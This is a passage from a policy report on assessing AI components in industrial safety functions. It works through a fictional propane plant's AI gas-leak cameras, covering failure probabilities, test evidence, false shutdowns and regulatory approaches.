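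US crash reporting has a different gap. An order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and revised in 2025 required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, or driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. It did not cover cars that had only automatic emergency braking (AEB). If AEB in such a car failed to brake for a pedestrian, police might record the crash without anyone establishing that the system had failed.

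The modes differ partly because their systems face different numbers of demands. Suppose 10 million cars and 1,000 aircraft each face one demand every ten years, and a fault makes their systems miss 1 per cent of demands. The cars miss 10,000 demands a year, so a regulator with good records could find the fault quickly. The aircraft miss one a year, which could kill hundreds of people. Waiting for evidence from service is feasible for cars, though people are injured while it accumulates, and is a very poor way to learn about aircraft.

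The other safeguards matter too. Emergency braking backs up a human driver, so a system that misses many hazards can still prevent crashes if it rarely brakes without cause. An obstacle detector on a driverless train may have no backup. A train or car can also usually stop safely, unlike an aircraft in flight.

Legal history explains much of the remaining difference between sectors. The United States has always required approval for airliners, but in the 1960s, long before cars contained learned models, it chose to let carmakers certify their own vehicles. Neither system is sufficient on its own. The 737 MAX passed certification before its two crashes, and the dispute over what Cruise told regulators shows how much enforcement after an accident can depend on the company's own account.

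## How should a regulator assess an AI safety component?

Sector rules leave many decisions about a particular AI system to an inspector or assessor, as the example of a fictional chemical plant shows. The plant pumps liquid propane through an outdoor pump area. When gas reaches the fixed detectors around the pumps, the detectors close the isolation valves. The plant's managers now want infrared cameras with an AI model that recognises leaking gas and closes the same valves. The plant's figures are invented, but published tests of real gas detection systems show which evidence would be hard to get.

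### Does the AI add a safeguard or replace one?

The fixed detectors have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.05, so they miss one dangerous leak in 20. The AI system has a PFD of 0.2 and misses one in five. The table assumes that the two fail independently and that the plant has one dangerous leak every ten years.

| Arrangement | PFD | Undetected dangerous leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed detectors alone | 0.05 | One in 200 years |
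| Either system can close the valves | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | One in 1,000 years |
| The AI replaces the fixed detectors | 0.2 | One in 50 years |
| Both systems must agree before the valves close | 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24 | One in 42 years |

Adding the product to the existing system makes the plant five times safer, but replacing the existing system with it makes the plant four times less safe. Managers might choose the last arrangement to avoid false shutdowns, but it is the worst of the four because a miss by either system leaves the valves open.

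An added safeguard can also gradually become a replacement. If managers neglect the fixed detectors because the cameras are there, and the detectors' PFD rises to 0.25, the combined PFD returns to 0.05 and the plant is no safer than before it bought the cameras. A regulator approving an additional safeguard should therefore name the detectors that must stay and specify how often technicians must test them.

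The regulator should also ask why the plant needs AI. CISA advises owners to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before turning to a more complex one. If extra fixed detectors could also bring the probability of failure on demand (PFD) down to 0.01 at a similar cost, the regulator would have much simpler evidence to check.

### Seven questions for the plant

| Question | Evidence that should satisfy the regulator | Evidence that should not |
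|---|---|---|
| Which hazard, and which demands? | A stated gas, leak size, area and response time, with an estimate of how often such leaks occur | A brochure that promises "real-time leak detection" |
| How much risk reduction does the plant claim? | A PFD for the whole function, from camera to valve | The model's accuracy on single images |
| What does the AI share with other safeguards? | A list of shared parts, and tests on leaks that the fixed detectors miss | A statement that cameras are a different technology |
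| What evidence covers the hard conditions? | Separate results for planted leaks in fog, rain, steam and darkness | An average mostly from clear weather |
| What happens on a false activation? | The number of false shutdowns a year in a trial at the plant, and the risk of each restart | A false positive percentage from another site |
| What can operators do in the time available? | Timed, unannounced drills on the real screens | A written instruction to check the AI |
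| What forces a new assessment? | A list of changes agreed in advance, with automatic updates switched off | The supplier's word that the new version is more accurate |

### The demand and the claim

Suppose the plant defines a demand as a propane leak of at least 50 kg an hour, and the valves must start to close within 30 seconds. This definition determines which test results are relevant.

McManemin, Juéry and colleagues tested eight commercial systems at a site in France (*Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies*, 2026). One of them, an infrared camera, detected every methane release above 5 kg an hour, which is encouraging because the plant's leaks are at least ten times as large. But the organisers announced when each release started and ended, most releases lasted about 45 minutes, and the companies then had up to four weeks to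 submit their results. The test was designed to compare ways of measuring emissions, and it cannot show whether a camera would find an unexpected leak within 30 seconds.

Detection can take much longer in more realistic tests. Cheptonui, Levin and Zimmerle tested three continuous monitoring systems at Colorado State University. They added the background emissions that a gas site produces in normal operation, and detection took between 5.5 and 21.2 hours. For two of the systems, they could not estimate a probability of detection. A delay of several hours may be acceptable when the purpose is to find and repair leaks, but it is too long for a shutdown system.

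The plant's claim of 0.2 for the AI is modest enough to test. A test on 100 independent, representative leaks supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence if the system misses no more than 13. A system that misses 20 per cent of leaks would almost always fail this test, while one that misses 10 per cent would pass about 88 per cent of the time. The supplier therefore needs a system clearly better than the claim to be likely to pass.

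### Shared parts and shared blind spots

The AI and the existing system close the same valves. If the valves have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, adding the AI reduces the PFD of the whole safety function from about 0.055 to 0.015. The function becomes about 3.7 times less likely to fail instead of five, and no improvement to the cameras could bring its PFD below 0.005.

The calculation also assumes that the AI misses only 20 per cent of the leaks that the fixed detectors miss. It could miss 60 per cent of them if the same leaks are hard for both systems to detect, and the combined PFD would then be 0.03 instead of 0.01. *LangGas* (2025), a paper on recognising gas in video, reports that small leaks sometimes went undetected. *Point sensor networks struggle to detect and quantify short controlled releases* (2024) describes a similar weakness in fixed sensors. A small leak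 that lasts only a few minutes might therefore escape both systems. The plant would learn most from test leaks in the places and wind directions where its fixed detectors do worst.

### Missing evidence for fog and rain

Developers have little precisely labelled footage of real gas leaks. *LangGas* therefore created a synthetic data set, and had to judge its method's results on real videos by eye. Synthetic leaks can help a developer build a model, but they are weak evidence of how it will perform at a particular plant in bad weather.

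Test results can also leave out the effects of bad weather. In the French tests, heavy rain and dense fog prevented some measurements. When a company gave no estimate for a release because of conditions such as cloud or heavy rain, the analysts excluded that release. This is fair when comparing measuring instruments, but if a safety function cannot detect a leak in fog, that is a missed demand.

Suppose the plant's supplier runs 100 test leaks, ten of them in fog so thick that the cameras see nothing. The system misses all ten of those and nine of the other 90. The supplier could report a miss rate of 10 per cent by leaving out the fog tests, but the rate for the whole test is 19 per cent, and 19 misses is above the limit of 13.

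The plant could still use the cameras if it did not rely on them for protection in fog. The system would have to detect when fog blocks the cameras' view and alert the control room, and the plant would need another precaution during those hours, such as patrols with portable detectors.

### False shutdowns

Adding the AI cuts undetected leaks from 0.005 to 0.001 a year, a reduction of 0.004. But a restart follows each false shutdown, and if one restart in 5,000 causes an equally serious accident, 20 false shutdowns a year would cancel the whole benefit.

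*JVLGS* (2025), another paper on gas detection in video, reports that many earlier methods mistook noise or small movements for gas when there was no leak. Its method adds a step that removes false detections. A regulator should ask how many real leaks such a step causes the system to miss.

The plant cannot convert a published false positive rate into false shutdowns a year without knowing how often the system would report a leak there. *Assessing the Performance of Emerging and Existing Continuous Monitoring Solutions* describes blind tests of 13 systems over 12 weeks. Six could detect 90 per cent of releases at some leak rate within the tested range, and four of those six had false positive rates between 7.8 and 14.0 per cent. The plant can instead run the cameras for a year without connecting them to the valves and count the false shutdowns they would have caused.

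### What operators can do in 30 seconds

An operator is unlikely to notice a missed leak, confirm it and close the valves within 30 seconds, so the plant should not count the operator as another safeguard against these leaks.

Managers might instead let operators cancel a shutdown that looks false. If operators wrongly cancel 10 per cent of the AI's correct shutdowns, the AI's effective PFD rises from 0.2 to 0.28, and the combined PFD from 0.01 to 0.014. This increase could be acceptable in return for far fewer false shutdowns, but the plant needs drills to measure how often operators cancel correct ones. The drills should include night shifts and busy periods, and should show operators realistic images of both leaks and harmless steam.

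Adelard's report for ONR on the safety characteristics of AI warns that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone to take the blame for the AI's errors. A regulator can check for this by asking what happened to the last operator who cancelled a shutdown or delayed production.

### Changes that need a new assessment

ONR does not expect every change to require complete revalidation. The propane plant should run a full set of new test leaks after retraining the model, changing the detection threshold or installing a different camera. If technicians move one camera, tests in the area it covers may be enough.

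An update can improve an AI component's average accuracy while reducing the protection it provides. Suppose an update lowers the AI's overall miss rate from 20 to 15 per cent but, for leaks that the fixed detectors miss, raises it from 20 to 40 per cent. The supplier can truthfully call the new version more accurate, yet the combined probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the detectors and the AI doubles from 0.01 to 0.02.

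Changes elsewhere in the plant can affect how well the AI works or how much safety depends on it, even if the software stays the same. A new steam vent could block a camera's view, and removing a fixed detector would leave the AI as the only protection in that spot. The plant's ordinary procedure for approving modifications should therefore include a check for such effects.

### Monitoring after approval

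The AI gives no alert when it misses a leak, so the plant will learn of the leak only from another source, such as a fixed detector, a patrol or a worker who smells gas. The plant should keep camera recordings long enough for technicians to check what the AI did in each case. CISA recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components. For this plant, the log should also record the software version, the weather, how the fixed detectors responded and what the operator did.

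One plant will collect very little evidence this way. If it has a dangerous leak every ten years and the AI's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.2, the AI will miss a leak once every 50 years on average. Fifty such plants using the same product would average one miss a year between them. Regulators therefore need plants to report misses even when another safeguard prevented harm, and to identify the product version so that the reports can be combined.

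HSE plans to consult in 2026/27 on possible changes to Britain's rules for reporting injuries and dangerous occurrences. It could use the consultation to propose making missed demands and serious false activations by AI safety components reportable. HSE regulates both the supply of work equipment and its use, so it could follow up a fault at one plant with the supplier and the supplier's other customers.

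Deliberate leaks can provide evidence between real ones. *METEC Controlled Test Protocol* (Zimmerle, 2020) sets out a method for testing continuous gas monitors, and a regulator could adapt it. In its single-blind tests, the people running the monitor do not know the details of each release. The tests measure the probability of detection and the time it takes, across a range of weather and leak rates. The propane plant could not safely create a 50 kg leak beside running pumps, so it might combine small releases on site with larger ones at a test centre.

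Suppose the plant carries out 12 unannounced test releases a year and must withdraw the AI if the AI misses too many of them. The table shows how often two possible limits on misses would lead to withdrawal.

| Limit for withdrawal | AI still misses 20% | AI has deteriorated and misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more misses | 7% of years | 81% of years |
| Six or more misses | 2% of years | 61% of years |

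The stricter limit seems better here because the plant can manage without the AI for a few weeks while engineers investigate. It still has its fixed detectors and can add patrols. If the AI had replaced those detectors, withdrawing it would mean stopping production, and managers would have a strong reason to argue that the failed tests were unrepresentative.

The plant also needs information from its supplier. CISA says suppliers should disclose any sign that the AI can take inappropriate action. The contract should require this disclosure, the full test history (including failed versions) and reports of misses at other sites, and the plant has to settle these terms before it buys. A supplier that will not share its data with the plant could show it in confidence to the regulator or an independent assessor. If it refuses that too, the regulator should not give the plant credit for performance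 that nobody outside the supplier can check.

### Keep AI out of safety functions

Some engineers would reject the plant's proposal at once. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, interprets IEC 61508 as not recommending AI above SIL 1, although the relevant entry covers only fault correction. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI where high safety integrity levels are essential. It also notes that the target accuracy for models is typically 80 to 99 per cent, which is lower than those levels require.

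Accuracy can't be compared directly with the railway limits, because accuracy is a share of decisions and the limits are dangerous failures per hour. Khlaaf (2023) makes a better argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which is that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A developer can therefore follow every development method that the safety standards recommend and still not know how the model will behave. The developer has to find out by testing, which would take thousands of test demands for the higher safety integrity levels (SILs).

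This is a strong case against relying on AI alone for a demanding safety function. It is a much weaker case against an extra detector that can trigger shutdowns but not prevent them. Refusing the propane plant's cameras would leave it with 0.004 more undetected leaks a year, or one more a year across 250 similar plants. Regulators may give these leaks too little weight, because no report would list the absent cameras as a cause and so nobody would blame the regulator.

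### Allow AI with limited credit

A second approach is to let the plant install the AI but limit its credit, the risk reduction the plant may count in its calculations. Adelard comes close to this, since its route map accepts AI shutdown functions with a backup and only a modest reliability claim. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, offers some support. It recommends precaution where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe, but accepts that developers can use alternative safety arguments where AI does not fit conventional standards.

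The credit a regulator gives the AI determines which other precautions the plant can leave out. Suppose a plant would have one undetected leak in 200 years without the AI and must reduce that to one in 1,000 years. If the regulator accepts a fivefold reduction from the AI, the plant meets its target. If the regulator accepts only a twofold reduction, the assessed rate is one in 400 years, and the plant needs other precautions, perhaps more fixed detectors, to make up the difference.

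The main advantage is that a mistake about the AI does limited damage. If the cameras turn out to be useless but the fixed detectors are still in place, the PFD returns to 0.05. The claim is also small enough to check with about 100 test leaks. The drawback is that a fixed limit treats excellent and mediocre systems alike, which gives suppliers less reason to improve. Adelard recognises the related danger that restrictions could become so strict that AI loses its advantage over conventional equipment.

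### Accept AI wherever it beats what it replaces

A third position is that regulators should judge AI by its results. On this view, a plant should be free to switch to AI if it misses fewer leaks than the fixed detectors and causes no greater harm in other ways. No regulator covered here goes quite this far, but Britain's goal-setting approach is the closest. HSE wants to reach a point where AI risk "is no longer novel" and companies manage it like any other risk. ONR expects operators to compare AI with the alternatives over the whole life of a system.

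The best argument for this position is that existing safeguards often perform worse than their official figures suggest. The fixed detectors' PFD of 0.05 might be based only on how often the instruments break down, which would leave out leaks where the wind carries the gas away from every detector. If planted leaks showed that the fixed detectors miss 30 per cent, the AI, which misses 20 per cent, would be an improvement, and a regulator who compared 0.2 with 0.05 would have rejected the better system.

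A fair comparison has to expose the old and new systems to the same leaks, in the same weather and with the same time limit. ONR acknowledges that there is often little real-world data for such comparisons. Even a fair test covers only the conditions present during it, and the old system's weaknesses may be better understood than the new one's.

British law also requires the plant to take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable, so outperforming the old system is not enough. If the plant can keep the fixed detectors at modest cost, it would probably have to do so even if the AI were better. In the example with fairly tested detectors, using both systems would reduce the PFD from 0.2 for the AI alone to 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2), if the two failed independently.

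For the propane plant, the evidence favours giving the cameras limited credit. The regulator could approve them as an additional trigger for shutdown and, once the system has passed its tests, credit them with up to a fivefold risk reduction, but refuse to let them replace the fixed detectors. A plant with no working alternative, or one whose detectors perform badly in a fair test, would have a stronger case for relying on AI.

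### Who can carry out the assessment?

An assessor of the propane plant needs to understand both machine learning and gas leaks. ONR says regulators and operators both need this combination of knowledge, because they have to work out how a weakness in the AI could lead to harm. ONR is investing in further training for its inspectors, and HSE is building up its specialist staff and plans new guidance. HSE has also examined AI in process safety in a project supported by Britain's AI Security Institute.

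Inspectors also lack finished reference material. The planned specification on functional safety and AI will include a part with examples of application, but that part was still a committee draft in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Until it is finished, two inspectors could reach different conclusions about the same cameras. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing anonymised versions of their decisions, including refusals.

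Detailed assessments also take a lot of work. ONR's latest sandbox needed seven months and ten project partners to examine two applications. So far ONR has paid for its sandboxes with competitive government grants. It is considering other options, including industry funding based on priorities that the industry agrees on. This could pay for more work, but it would give companies influence over which questions the regulator studies first.

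Independent assessors can fill some of the gap, but few people have the right skills, and the same firms may work for both the regulator and the companies it regulates. In ONR's earlier sandbox pilot, an industry forum paid Adelard to write parts of a mock safety case and help run the exercise. Adelard had already worked with ONR, and it later wrote the 2026 reports that advise ONR on how to regulate AI. ONR disclosed the arrangement, and there is no sign that it distorted the advice. The pilot also led to no approvals. But in a real application, a firm that helped write the plant's safety case should not assess it.

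Test sites can raise similar concerns. TotalEnergies, an energy company with an interest in gas detection, owns the French site, although a team from Stanford University helped run the tests and the suppliers learned the true leak rates only after submitting their results. Blind tests like this reduce the need to trust any one party. A regulator with few AI specialists could still choose the times, places and sizes of the test leaks at the propane plant, keep them secret from the plant and its supplier, and count how many leaks the system finds within 30 seconds.
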